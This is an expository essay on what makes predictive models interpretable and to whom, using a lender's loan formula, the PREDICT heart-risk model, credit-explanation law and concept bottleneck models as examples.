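The researchers also invented a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both versions of the model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the predicted price was much too high. People who saw the weights were less likely to correct it, at least in some of the experiments:

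| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Did people who saw weights correct the price less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices typical of the whole United States | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every flat before they saw the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people got a warning about unusual flats | Yes without the warning, no clear difference with it |

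The number of covariates had no strong effect on whether people corrected the price, and the fourth experiment used only the two-covariate version. Seeing the weights made people worse at correcting the price, perhaps because the numbers drew their attention away from the flat. A lender that shows its officers the formula could therefore ask them to look through each application first.

### What a new idea costs

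Lage and colleagues, who tested rules about aliens, separated several ways in which an explanation can grow. They estimated how many seconds each addition cost people who answered correctly:

| Addition | Rules about medicines | Rules about meals |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more item in each line's recommendation | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more defined idea | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| One more appearance of each condition | 1.9 | 0.9 |

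Only new ideas added a statistically clear difficulty in both subjects, while repeating conditions had no statistically clear effect in either. An idea here is a combination of conditions that comes up more than once, such as "rainy and grumpy, or calm". In half the cases, the researchers defined it on a separate line and referred to it by name. In the other half, they wrote it out in full each time.

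They expected names to save time, but names slowed people down by 13 seconds for medicines and 8 seconds for meals. One possible reason is that participants had to find two lines, the definition and the rule that used it, instead of one long line. Unlike "CIA", the names also meant nothing to participants beforehand. Sokol and Vogt point out that people who meet the same material repeatedly can turn it into new chunks that they recall easily. After a few months, a loan officer may think naturally in terms of "repayment history", but an applicant who reads the phrase once also has to look up its definition.

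None of the additions clearly made people less accurate. But Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so they could take longer instead of making mistakes. In pilot studies with time limits, people made many more mistakes. An officer who can apply a long rule correctly on a quiet afternoon may therefore misapply it when there is a queue.

### Remembering a model and using it

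Abdul and colleagues tested how well people remembered whole models that predicted house prices in Boston. In one study, 305 people saw displays with 4, 8 or 12 covariates, knowing they would have to answer questions from memory. Each covariate was shown as a curve, as a straight line in its own graph, or only as a bar for its weight.

The more graphs there were, the longer people studied them. On the logarithmic scale that the researchers used for time, a typical curve added about twice as much as a straight line and nearly three times as much as a bar. For a given number of graphs, extra bends in the curves did not add any time, and Abdul and colleagues suggest that people take in several sections of a curve together. (These estimates are rough, since they account for only about a third of the variation in reading time. Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties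 of GAM Shape Plots*, by contrast, single out the number of kinks in a curve as a possible burden.)

In the main study, nearly 400 people each saw one of three models: a sparse weighted sum shown as bars, an additive model shown as curves, or a mixture of the two. People studied the bars and the mixture for less time than the curves and could reproduce them better from memory. They then saw the display again and had to say how much the price would change if a covariate went from one value to another. Those with curves answered most accurately, followed by those with the mixture and then those with bars. One participant with the mixture complained that its bars required too much arithmetic.

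People remembered the curves worst but used them most accurately. For a lender whose officers always have the model on screen, accuracy matters more than memory. We can't infer much about the general public from either result, because only 398 of the 1,858 people who started the survey passed its graph-reading test. Many of the others may have struggled with even one curve.

### Ten thousand weights

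Merry and colleagues address a model's size by asking for an explanation of every part of the model (structural coverage) and of every step at which parts combine (compositional coverage). For one part of the lender's original formula, the explanation might be the claim "each missed payment adds 0.7 to the score", with the weight as evidence.

For a weighted sum of 10,000 covariates, structural coverage is easy, if tedious, because the same kind of claim works for each covariate. Compositional coverage requires only one more claim, that all 10,000 effects add up. From this claim, though true, readers learn only that the model is a sum, not which covariates matter or why the model makes the predictions it does. Merry and colleagues conclude that such a model is most likely not explainable in any useful sense, although they allow for exceptions.

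A claim of the same form, "These five factors add up", is good enough for five covariates because a reader can look at all five and see what they do together. The argument therefore relies on an unspecified limit to how many covariates a reader can take in. Merry and colleagues accept this, and present their test as only one way to show that a model is explainable, so a model that fails it may still be explainable in some other way.

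One suggestion is to group the covariates and explain how each group works, then how the groups combine. A hospital could put age, sex and ethnicity in one group and laboratory results in another. But the groups have to be meaningful, and if software has generated 10,000 covariates by trying combinations, there may be no natural way to sort them.

Not everyone needs the whole model. Sokol and Vogt point out that readers of a long weighted sum, like readers of a large tree, can study the influence of a few chosen covariates and ignore the rest. An auditor who wants to know how the lender treats late rent can read that one term and get a correct answer. If she wants to know whether the lender disadvantages young people, the term for age is not enough, because job tenure, phone contract and months since the last move may all be connected with age. She has to know which terms to look for, and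 she could easily miss some among 10,000.

### Twelve risk factors in four groups

To show that grouping works, Merry and colleagues explain PREDICT, the cardiovascular model mentioned earlier. About a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use it to estimate a person's chance of having a heart attack, stroke or similar event within five years. It has 12 covariates and 3 interactions, with separate weights for men and women.

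Suppose a patient is a 66-year-old woman of European descent who smokes and lives in one of the poorest fifth of neighbourhoods. She is ten years older than the average woman in the data, and her systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two usual readings, is 149, which is 20 above average. Her cholesterol is average, and she has no other risk factors and takes no medicine. The last column of the table gives each group's contribution to her score, calculated from the published weights:

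| Group | Covariates | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | Age, ethnicity, neighbourhood deprivation, family history | 0.97 |
| Measurements | Systolic blood pressure, cholesterol ratio | 0.19 |
| Behaviour and illness | Smoking, diabetes, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) | 0.62 |
| Treatment | Medicines for blood pressure, cholesterol and clotting | 0 |

The total of 1.78 multiplies the rate of such events by e^1.78, or about 6. Her five-year risk is 9.5%, compared with 1.7% for a woman with average measurements and no special risk factors. A doctor can see from four numbers that age and deprivation account for over half the score and smoking for about a third.

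However, the doctor can't understand each group by itself. For a woman of average age, the same blood pressure would add 0.27, and for a woman ten years younger than average it would add 0.36. To understand the contribution of "measurements", the doctor has to know the patient's age, which belongs to another group. Diabetes also interacts with age, roughly doubling the rate of events at 40 but raising it by less than half at 70. The third interaction is between blood pressure and the medicine for it.

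All three interactions that Merry and colleagues list cross the boundaries between groups, although they say that two do. They deal with this by treating each interaction as part of the explanation of diabetes or blood pressure. The total is still correct, and perhaps no other arrangement of these 12 covariates would be tidier, but the four groups are less separate than they appear in the table.

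A group's contribution can also mislead a reader who doesn't know the reason for it. Taking medicine for blood pressure adds 0.34 to a woman's score if her blood pressure is average. Merry and colleagues explain that doctors prescribe the medicine to people who are already at higher risk, so the figure doesn't mean that the medicine is harmful.

The researchers wrote the explanation for academics who have experience with predictive models, and did not test whether doctors or patients understand it. Instead, they invite readers of their paper to check it. In the explanation, the extra risk of former smokers is 15–25%, but in the figures given as evidence it is 8–9%. The researchers had drafted the explanation with AI tools and then checked it by hand. They missed this mistake in a model with 12 covariates, so checking 10,000 explanations by hand looks hopeless.

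### Ten million votes

Some sums are far longer than that and still easy to understand. In an election, for example, 10 million people might each vote for one of two candidates, Ana or Ben. Each vote is a covariate, equal to 1 for Ana and 0 for Ben. Ana's total is the sum of all 10 million covariates, each with a weight of 1, and she wins if it is more than 5 million.

A child can understand the election, even though it fails Lipton's test of simulatability because nobody could step through the calculation in reasonable time. It also has a thousand times as many covariates as the regression that Merry and colleagues consider hopeless. Knowing that all the effects add up is nearly enough to understand the election, though it is almost no help with the regression.

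The difference is that votes are interchangeable. If two voters swap their ballots, the result stays the same. The result depends only on how many people voted for Ana, so the model in effect has a single covariate. Election officials can also split the votes into any groups, such as polling stations, and add up the subtotals. These groups don't have to mean anything, unlike the groups in PREDICT.

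If every voter instead had a different weight, such as 0.83 for one and 1.12 for the next, with no pattern, the result would still be a sum of votes, but the number of people who voted for Ana would no longer decide it. The election would be as hard to understand as the regression, because nobody could explain why she won without going through the list of weights and votes.

People can understand many unequal weights if one rule sets them all. Thousands of shareholders may have thousands of different weights in a vote at a company's annual meeting, but the vote is easy to understand because each share carries one vote.

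A large number of covariates can also be hard to take in even when they are all of the same kind. The 784 pixels in a picture of a digit all measure brightness, but each has its own position, and rearranging them can turn a 3 into an 8 or into no digit at all. Conversely, a model can be easy to explain when its covariates differ in kind but are interchangeable in the calculation. If the lender lists 300 warning signs, such as late rent or a recent house move, and gives one point for each, an officer can explain the method in a sentence. But an applicant who wants to know why she got her score still needs to see which signs applied to her.

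The limit therefore seems to be on how many different things a reader has to learn about the covariates, rather than on how many covariates there are. The reader has one thing to learn about the votes, three about the covariates in the original loan formula and 300 about the lender's long sum. For PREDICT, a count of twelve is too low, because each interaction is one more thing to learn.

The experiments fit this idea but don't test it. Lage and colleagues found that repeating a condition slowed people down only a little, while a new idea slowed them down a lot, and the spreadsheet users Hermans and colleagues tested had no trouble with a sum of 41 cells in one column. But in the experiments on house prices, every additional covariate was a new kind of thing, so the results fit either way of counting. A better test would give one group a sum of forty covariates with the same weight, and another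 group the same covariates with forty different weights.

### What a shorter model leaves out

Even if a model's covariates are all different, a lender can shorten it by dropping some. Sometimes the shorter model predicts just as well. The two models of New York flats each accounted for 82% of the variation in prices, so the six additional covariates only gave people more to read. In other cases the predictions get much worse, as they did when the forests that predicted who smokes were limited to five covariates instead of 24.

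Among models of a given accuracy, the one with the fewest covariates also isn't always the easiest to read. Abdul and colleagues compared sparse weighted sums with additive models, which show the effects of covariates as curves, on four datasets. The additive models were generally more accurate. For two of the datasets, a mixture of curves and bars was about as accurate as the full set of curves, and they estimated that it was about as easy to read as the sparse sum. For another, a few curves could replace a larger number of straight-line terms.

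An overall measure of accuracy may not show what individual people lose when a model uses fewer covariates. According to Merry and colleagues, PREDICT scores 73% on a measure of how well it ranks people by risk, where guessing would score 50%. Age alone scores 69%. Using only age instead of all 12 covariates would therefore lower the score by just four points, but the model would give a smoker and a non-smoker of the same age the same risk, even though smoking raises the rate of events by 86% for women and 66% for men. It would also be useless to a patient who wants to know how to lower her risk.

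Dropping a covariate can also be unfair to individuals, because it can change the weights on the others. If borrowers with high debts tend to miss payments, and the lender drops debt from its formula, missed payments will partly stand in for debt. Someone who missed two payments but owes almost nothing may then get a higher risk score because other people who missed payments had large debts.

Developers can also often find several short models that are about equally accurate but use different covariates, like Rossberg and colleagues' two models of smoking. Suppose the lender finds that these two formulas rank its past borrowers equally well:

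risk score = −2.5 + 0.7 × missed payments + 0.03 × debt as a percentage of income

risk score = −1.2 + 0.8 × missed payments − 0.1 × years in the job

The usual applicant, with 2 missed payments, debts at 40% of her income and 5 years in her job, scores 0.1 with the first formula and −0.1 with the second. A lender that refuses everyone with a score above 0 would refuse her under the first formula and give her the loan under the second. If it used the first, it could truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan with lower debts, but she would also have got it if the lender had used the second formula.

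The lender can use this freedom to pick the formula whose covariates its applicants understand best or can most easily change. But nobody can tell from one short formula that the others exist, and job tenure may be related to default even if the formula leaves it out. An auditor should therefore ask which other short models the lender considered, and how many applicants would have got a different answer from them.

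## Who the explanation is for

An auditor may need to know which other short models the lender considered, but a loan applicant has little use for the list. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) cites interviews by Bhatt and colleagues in which many organisations said they wanted to give users insight into their models, but only the developers used the explanations.

### How recipients differ

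Suresh and colleagues describe the recipients of an explanation by three kinds of knowledge: formal (from long study), instrumental (skill with tools) and personal (from their own lives). Each kind can be about machine learning, the subject of the data, or the society in which people use the model. Researchers often rank recipients from novice to expert instead, but that scale doesn't fit a lender whose most experienced loan officer knows a great deal about why people default and nothing about log-odds, while its developer knows the reverse.

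Personal knowledge is easy to overlook. If the applicant missed both payments because she was in hospital, she may be the only person who knows that. Somebody who remembers American lenders refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods will see why a covariate based on postcode needs scrutiny, even if he can't follow the formula. People also apply knowledge from one field to another. Suresh and colleagues describe a study by Cai and colleagues in which medical practitioners wanted an introduction to AI but already knew from other clinical technology that its output would not be perfect. They could also suggest cases to test it on.

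Recipients with the same knowledge may still want different things. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, sort people by their role in relation to a model, and apply the roles to a loan:

- creators, who build or own the model (the lender or an outside company)
- operators, who enter the data and receive the output (staff who deal with customers)
- executors, who are responsible for the decision (more senior staff, who decide how to use the output)
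- decision-subjects, whom the decision affects (the applicant)
- data-subjects, whose records the creators used for training (mostly past applicants)
- examiners, who audit or investigate (a regulator or ombudsman)

Past applicants are the easiest group to overlook. One of them might ask the lender to delete her records and expect the model to change. Tomsett and colleagues point out that a method that looks up similar past cases changes as soon as records are deleted, but a neural network's weights stay the same until somebody retrains it. The loan formula's weights also stay the same until the lender refits it.

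A person's role doesn't determine what they want to know. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, divide the people involved in interpretability into builders, breakers and consumers of models. Suresh and colleagues object that "consumers" could include both a doctor and her patient, who need different explanations. Nearly everyone, in any role, wants to know whether the model is biased. A person's needs can also change within the same role. For example, a loan officer who has seen a thousand scores no longer needs an explanation of what a score is.

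How much of an explanation people can use depends on how much time they have and on their power to act on it. The applicant can pay off debts or dispute a record, the officer may be able to overrule the score, the auditor can demand other people's files, and the developer can change the formula. Sometimes it isn't clear who has this power. Tomsett and colleagues disagreed among themselves about who makes the decision when a model advises on medical treatment. The doctor recommends a treatment and is held responsible, but the patient has the final say unless she is a child or too ill to decide.

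### One refusal, explained four times

The typical applicant has 2 missed payments, debts equal to 40% of her income and 5 years in her job. Her score is 0.1, and the lender refuses everyone who scores above 0.

If she wants to know how to get the loan next time, the lender could tell her, "You would have got it if your debts had been 36% of your income, or if you had been in your job for one more year." On an income of 36,000, she would have to owe 1,440 less. She doesn't need to know the weights or add anything up. Her missed payments raise her score more than anything else, but the explanation leaves them out because she can't undo them.

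Suppose instead that she thinks the lender's records are wrong. Then she needs to hear about missed payments: "Our records show two missed payments. With one, you would have got the loan." She has the same knowledge and the same few minutes, but she needs a different covariate because her purpose is different.

The loan officer has to judge whether the score fits the applicant, and he can use the contributions to do so. The formula starts at −2, adds 1.4 for missed payments and 1.2 for debts, and subtracts 0.5 for years in the job. The 1.4 for missed payments may prompt him to ask why the applicant missed them. He needs to understand the sum, but not the conversion from log-odds to a probability.

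The auditor wants to know whether the lender puts young people at a disadvantage, so she needs the whole formula, its limit and the definition of each covariate. A 45-year-old with 15 years in the job scores 1.4 points lower than a 22-year-old with one year and an otherwise identical record, a difference equal to two missed payments. She also needs the applicants' ages, which the model doesn't use, because she has to compare decisions across age groups. Nobody can make such comparisons from a single refusal. *Seven challenges for harmonizing explainability requirements* (Chen and Storchan, 2021) describes how New York's financial regulator investigated complaints that the Apple Card treated spouses unequally. The regulator concluded that differences in the spouses' credit reports fully accounted for the alleged inequities, which neither spouse could have known from one decision.

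The developer needs to see the model as the computer runs it. He sees years in the job as −0.5 standard deviations, with a weight of −0.6, and the model's constant as −2.8. If the software read 60 months on an application form as 60 years, the score would be −5.4 and the applicant would get her loan. To find the error, he would have to follow every step from the form to the output, including steps that the other three never see.

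| Recipient | Purpose | Covariates | Operations | Number of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Get the loan next time | Debt, years in the job | None | 2 changes |
| Loan officer | Check that the score fits the person | All three | Addition | 3 contributions, a constant and a limit |
| Auditor | Find unfair patterns | All three, plus age | Weighted sum, limit, comparison of groups | The formula and a table of decisions |
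| Developer | Find and fix errors | All three, before and after standardising | All of them, including the conversion to a probability | Every fitted number and processing step |

The lender has a reason to keep the applicant's explanation short. Tomsett and colleagues note that it may worry that applicants who understand the model too well will game it. Paying off 1,440 reduces what the applicant owes, but if she borrows the money from her brother and doesn't mention it, the covariate improves while her total debt stays the same. An explanation helps her do either, so the lender has to consider how easily people can change a covariate without changing what it is supposed to measure.

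Explanations can also reveal a model that the lender wants to keep secret. The loan formula has a constant and three weights, so four applicants who knew their exact scores could usually work out all four numbers. Applicants can learn a lot even without scores. Chen and Storchan, who worked at JPMorgan, give the example of customers of Chase, the bank's consumer business, who discovered its "5/24 rule" by comparing which applications it had approved.

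### A property of the model, or a relation to a reader

These four versions come from one model, but a model may still be interpretable in itself. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, define an AI as explainable to a particular audience if the details or reasons it gives make the way it works clear or easy to follow. They argue that the audience entirely determines what counts as a reason and whether it makes anything clear. But they use "interpretability" for a passive characteristic of the model, the level at which it makes sense to a human observer, and attribute it to the model's design.

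Tomsett and colleagues go further and make interpretability depend on the recipient. They define it as the degree to which someone gains and can use the information in a model's explanations and in whatever is visible of its workings. By this definition, the loan formula's interpretability differs between the auditor and the applicant, and can't be rated without specifying the recipient.

A regulator might prefer to certify a model once, because it can't interview every future applicant. A lender choosing between two models today can't wait to hear from its customers either. A count of covariates or operations avoids both problems, as does a formula's readability score. Merry and colleagues want their test to serve regulators too, but it relies on evidence that the intended audience accepts, so a regulator could use it to certify a model only for a named audience.

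The proposals can be combined. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues think it is hard to measure objectively whether somebody has understood a model, but that it may be possible to measure how far its internals can be explained. A lender could use a measure of explainability to discard models that are clearly too hard to explain, then test the rest on people. That measure would still rest on assumptions about readers, since the number of covariates would not matter if people could take in ten thousand as easily as three.

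### Legible to whom?

If interpretability always depends on the reader, calling a model interpretable may seem to tell us nothing about it. Any model is interpretable to some imaginable reader, perhaps one with a perfect memory and unlimited time, and uninterpretable to some other reader. A lender could call its neural network interpretable because its developers are familiar with it, and tell applicants who complained that they were the wrong audience.

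Whether a model is understandable can depend on the person and still be an objective matter. Legibility also depends on the reader. A letter 9 millimetres tall is legible from six metres to a person with normal eyesight, but not to many people who need glasses and aren't wearing them. An optician can check whether a given person can read it from there, and the result doesn't depend on the printer's opinion or the reader's confidence. "Legible" therefore has a definite meaning once we specify who is reading and from where.

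Sankaran (2022), in *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI*, draws a similar comparison between models and charts. A good chart is legible and well labelled. It also suits its audience, since people differ in how well they read data and which kinds of chart they know. Researchers have nevertheless developed design methods and formal criteria for charts. Sankaran thinks they can do the same for models, without making blanket judgments about approaches.

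Interpretability can also be measured as a relation. Tomsett and colleagues describe a definition by Dhurandhar and colleagues that measures a procedure's interpretability by how well a particular recipient, human or machine, performs a specific task. For the lender, a result might read: "After ten minutes' training, 90% of our loan officers can say how one more missed payment would change an applicant's score." The lender could test that claim and find it false. Even if true, it would not justify sending the same formula to applicants, because the lender hadn't tested them.

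The comparison with eyesight has limits. Opticians can agree on a standard eye and chart, but there is no standard loan applicant. The applicant's purpose also matters, since one who wants advice needs different information from one who wants to complain, whereas people read a letter on the chart in much the same way whatever their purpose. A certificate of interpretability would therefore have to specify both the reader and the task.

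Some comparisons between models hold for nearly everyone. If the covariates are equally familiar, hardly any reader will find 300 unrelated weights easier to understand than three, because people differ much less in memory and patience than these models do in size. In such cases we can call one model easier to understand without saying for whom. We have to say for whom when the ranking changes from one reader to another, as it might if the shorter of two formulas used liver enzymes and the longer one used age and height.

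Developers can state some of this in advance. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, propose that every explanation method should come with a standard description. Among other things, it would specify the method's audience, the level and type of background knowledge the explanation requires, and its intended uses. A lender could see from the sheet that a method intended for statisticians is unsuitable for applicants. Naming an audience doesn't prove that it understands the explanation, so Sokol and Flach include a separate entry for user studies and other tests.

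### One claim with several kinds of evidence

Writing a separate explanation for every level of knowledge would be expensive for a lender. It can avoid some of this work by separating a claim from the evidence for it, as Merry and colleagues do. In one of their examples, part of a medical model calculates a × (age − 50)² + b, where a is positive. The claim is that this part gives a U-shaped risk curve, lowest at age 50. A patient can understand the claim from a sketch.

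People can then check it in different ways. A statistician can differentiate the formula to get 2a × (age − 50), which is zero at 50. The second derivative, 2a, is positive, so the curve has its minimum there. A doctor who has forgotten calculus can enter the ages 40, 50 and 60 and see that 40 and 60 give the same result, which is higher than the result for 50. Her three trials could miss a bump at 45, which the statistician's proof rules out, but she has checked something for herself and can try more ages if she is still in doubt.

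Separating claims from evidence helps with differences in technical knowledge more than with differences in purpose. The applicant who wants a loan and the auditor who suspects unfairness need different claims, however well they know statistics. They can share the evidence, because the loan formula shows both that lower debts would have got the applicant her loan and that fourteen more years in a job offset two missed payments. So the lender needs one accurate record of the model and a separate set of claims for each purpose.

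The weakness of this arrangement is that someone who receives only the claim has to trust that another person has checked the evidence, and that the claim is about the model the lender actually used. An Austrian customer had good reason to doubt this.

### A refused phone contract

A mobile phone operator refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract for €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also told her a score, which according to the Austrian court indicated very good credit.

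European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Austrian court appointed an expert to decide what that meant for CK. He wanted the company to disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. He also wanted a list of scores that the same calculation had produced over a year, so that she could check this information.

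In the resulting judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that neither a complex mathematical formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. Even if the calculation is complicated, the company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way that lets the customer understand which of her data it used.

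The judges based this partly on the purpose of the right. People have to understand the reasons for an automated decision before they can contest it. The judges also compared translations of the law. The word for "meaningful" suggests usefulness in the Dutch and Portuguese versions, relevance in the Romanian, and importance in the Spanish and Polish, while the English and German words can also suggest intelligibility. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so a relevant formula isn't enough if the customer can't understand it.

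The Court of Justice suggested that it might be enough to tell a customer how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, as the sentences for the loan applicant above do. But the national court decides whether an explanation is adequate. It is also unclear whether the lender's three-term formula would count as "complex". The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), leaves out that word and rejects "the mere communication of an algorithm", but it isn't binding.

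Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company making this argument must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. Austria could not keep a law that, as a rule, denied customers access whenever access would expose a trade secret. This arrangement resembles the separation of claims from evidence, because the customer receives a plain account and the authority or court can demand the formula to check it.

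### Four reasons, and two ways to choose them

American credit law focuses more on which covariates counted against an applicant than on how the lender combined them. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give its main reasons. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the act, sets no number but advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against her, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that she had lived at her address for too short a time.

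The commentary allows more than one way to choose the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant with people who only just passed, or with all applicants, and pick the factors on which she did worst by comparison. The choice can change the answer completely. Suppose these are the averages:

| | Missed payments | Debt | Years in the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual applicant | 2 | 40% | 5 |
| People who only just passed | 2 | 45% | 8 |
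| All applicants | 1 | 30% | 8 |

Compared with people who only just passed, the usual applicant does worse only on years in the job, by 0.3 points. Compared with all applicants, she does worse by 0.7 points on missed payments and by 0.3 on each of the other two. So the lender could truthfully give "years in the job" as its only reason or put "missed payments" first. The first answer may surprise an officer who has seen that her years in the job lower her score. But the people who only just passed have more years in the job, which lower their scores further.

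The limit of four makes the reasons easier for an applicant to take in, but she doesn't learn what they were measured against. She also can't tell from "years in the job" that one more year would have been enough. Under the European suggestion she would learn this, but she may learn nothing about covariates that would not have changed the decision by themselves.

### The EU AI Act's two audiences

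The EU's AI Act has separate provisions for organisations that use a model and people affected by it. Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. When an organisation bases certain decisions on a high-risk system's output, Article 86 gives the people affected a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right also covers decisions with human involvement, so it can apply to an applicant whose loan officer looked at the score before refusing her.

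The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it postponed the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, including credit-assessment systems, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The act's amended *Article 113* applies the later date to the sections that contain Article 13.

Article 86 is in another chapter, so its wording suggests that it has applied since the general date of 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. An applicant who relied on Article 86 before then could face a dispute over whether the lender's system is high-risk. For automated decisions, she can already use the right that CK used.

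### Letting a language model do the explaining

A written notice can't answer questions. Sokol and Flach point out that a fixed explanation may list the most important factors but omit the one that interests the user. A language model given the lender's formula and the applicant's data could write to her in plain words and then answer her questions. It could also write a longer explanation for the auditor, or use another language for an applicant who prefers it.

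Some of the evidence for a benefit so far comes from people's own ratings, as in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, but a fluent, mistaken text might also have raised those ratings. Chen and Storchan cite a study of data scientists by Kaur and colleagues as a worrying sign that people trust AI-generated explanations too much, however well they know the subject. A lender therefore can't count on its officers to notice when a fluent explanation misdescribes the formula.

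The language model could easily make mistakes. It might write, "Missed payments were the biggest factor, so catching up on them will get you the loan." The first half is right if it refers to contributions to the score, but the second half is wrong because the formula counts a missed payment even if the borrower later makes it up. The language model might also explain the weight of −0.1 as "each year in your job cuts your risk by 10%". One more year lowers the applicant's odds of default by about 10%, but her probability of default falls only from 52.5% to 50%.

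Merry and colleagues used AI tools to draft their explanation of PREDICT and then checked it by hand, but the published text still gives the wrong extra risk for former smokers. It is unclear whether the tools introduced the error. The text reads well, so a reader has to compare it with the evidence to notice the mistake.

A lender could reduce the danger by having ordinary software do the calculation. When the applicant asks what would happen if she paid off 3,600, the software can reduce her debts from 40% to 30% of her income, run the formula and return a score of −0.2. The language model then only has to understand her question and put the answer into words, and a second program can check that the numbers in its reply match the calculation. This wouldn't catch every mistake. If she asks about "my loan", meaning the one she has just applied for, the language model may assume she means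 her car loan, and the numbers in its reply would still match the calculation.

To find out whether the translation works, a lender would have to check each sentence against the formula and, separately, ask applicants to predict how some change would affect their scores. Applicants may get the answer wrong even when the text is accurate. A satisfaction survey would not reveal errors in the text, because applicants may repeat them with great confidence and still be satisfied.

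## Neural networks, where the covariates must first be found

A lender can check a claim about missed payments against its formula because missed payments appear in the formula. Suppose the lender instead uses a neural network that reads applicants' letters. The inputs are word pieces, such as "pay" and "ments", and the network turns each one into a long list of numbers. Each layer combines these lists into new ones, and the last layer produces the risk of default. Nobody has labeled the numbers in between, and the same number may rise when a letter mentions illness or when it mentions football.

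Somebody must find units that can serve as covariates before an auditor can ask whether they make sense, how they combine or how many there are. The network's inputs are unsuitable because an input such as "ments" means as little by itself as a single pixel did in the tree that classified digits.

Readable inputs wouldn't solve the problem either. Merry and colleagues describe a small network with 4 inputs, two layers of 16 units each and one output. The inputs could be as familiar as debt and age, but the 32 units between them and the output have no names. Every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, making 336 connections, so nothing shows where one part of the calculation ends and another begins. They count about 10^101 possible groups of connections and conclude that nobody could find the meaningful ones. This overstates the difficulty, because software can search for useful groups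 without trying them all. They argue more convincingly that if a unit connects to only 3 of the 16 units in the next layer, the network's structure suggests where to look.

Single units, or neurons, are poor candidates for covariates in large networks because a neuron often responds to a mixture of unrelated concepts (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025, *Circuit Tracing*). One suspected reason is superposition, in which a network that has to represent more concepts than it has neurons spreads each concept over many neurons.

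### Choosing the concepts in advance

One way to get covariates with names is to choose them before training, as in a concept bottleneck model. For the lender, people would read several thousand old letters and mark whether each one mentions a permanent job, an illness that is now over, and so on. The first part of the model learns to predict these marks from a letter, and the second part predicts default from those predictions, perhaps with a weighted sum.

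This seems to meet all three conditions. The concepts have ordinary names, the second part can be as simple as the loan formula, and the developers decide how many concepts to use. A loan officer can also correct a concept that the model got wrong and see how the predicted risk changes.

But the first part is still an unreadable network. It might predict "permanent job" correctly from a formal writing style. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a network can predict a concept accurately without relying only on features specific to that concept.

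The second part can also use information that the names don't describe. Suppose the first part gives "permanent job" a value of 0.97 for most employees but 0.91 for those whose letters mention gambling. An officer would read both values as "yes". But if the second part is a decision tree, it can split applicants on "permanent job" at 0.94 and so treat a mention of gambling as a sign of higher risk, even though the concept has nothing to do with gambling.

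Researchers call this leakage, and they measure two forms of it. Task leakage means that a predicted concept contains more information about the outcome than the true concept does. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives this formula:

task leakage = (I(predicted concept; outcome) − I(true concept; outcome)) ÷ H(outcome)

H is the uncertainty about the outcome before anyone looks at the concept, and I is how much of it the concept removes. Negative results count as 0. If an applicant's true job status removes 10% of the uncertainty about default and the predicted status removes 15%, task leakage is 0.05. Inter-concept leakage occurs when two predicted concepts contain more information about each other than the true concepts do.

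*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs on both measures, with one training run for each:

| Design | Task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embeddings (a list of numbers for each concept) | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The energy-based design has the lowest leakage score, near zero, because it predicts the outcome from the image and not from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore a good sign only if the model uses its concepts. The figures for concept embeddings are consistent with a warning in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) that these richer representations tend to leak more and may make a model less interpretable than a standard bottleneck.

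A model can even predict well from concepts that mean nothing. Suppose a network describes each picture by 500 numbers, and weighted sums of these numbers can separate the categories. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) shows that a flat bottleneck made of random mixtures of the numbers will very probably still separate the categories, as long as the number of mixtures grows in proportion to how many numbers the network uses. This is because the original numbers can be worked out from enough different sums, just as the loan formula can be worked out from four applicants' scores. A developer could name the mixtures "red wing" or "long beak", and the model's accuracy would be the same even though the names were false.

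The lender could prevent some leakage by rounding every concept to 0 or 1 before the second part uses it. This removes the difference between 0.97 and 0.91, but also the difference between 0.97 and 0.55, so an officer can no longer see when the network was uncertain. *Concept Flow Models* instead splits the prediction into a series of smaller decisions, each with a few concepts of its own, which makes random concepts much less likely to work. Other designs deliberately let unnamed information reach the second part through a bypass around the concepts. A reader who follows all the named concepts can then still miss the information that decided the case.

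### Finding features and labelling them afterwards

A concept bottleneck can only contain concepts that somebody thought of. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find units in an existing network without anyone choosing what the units mean.

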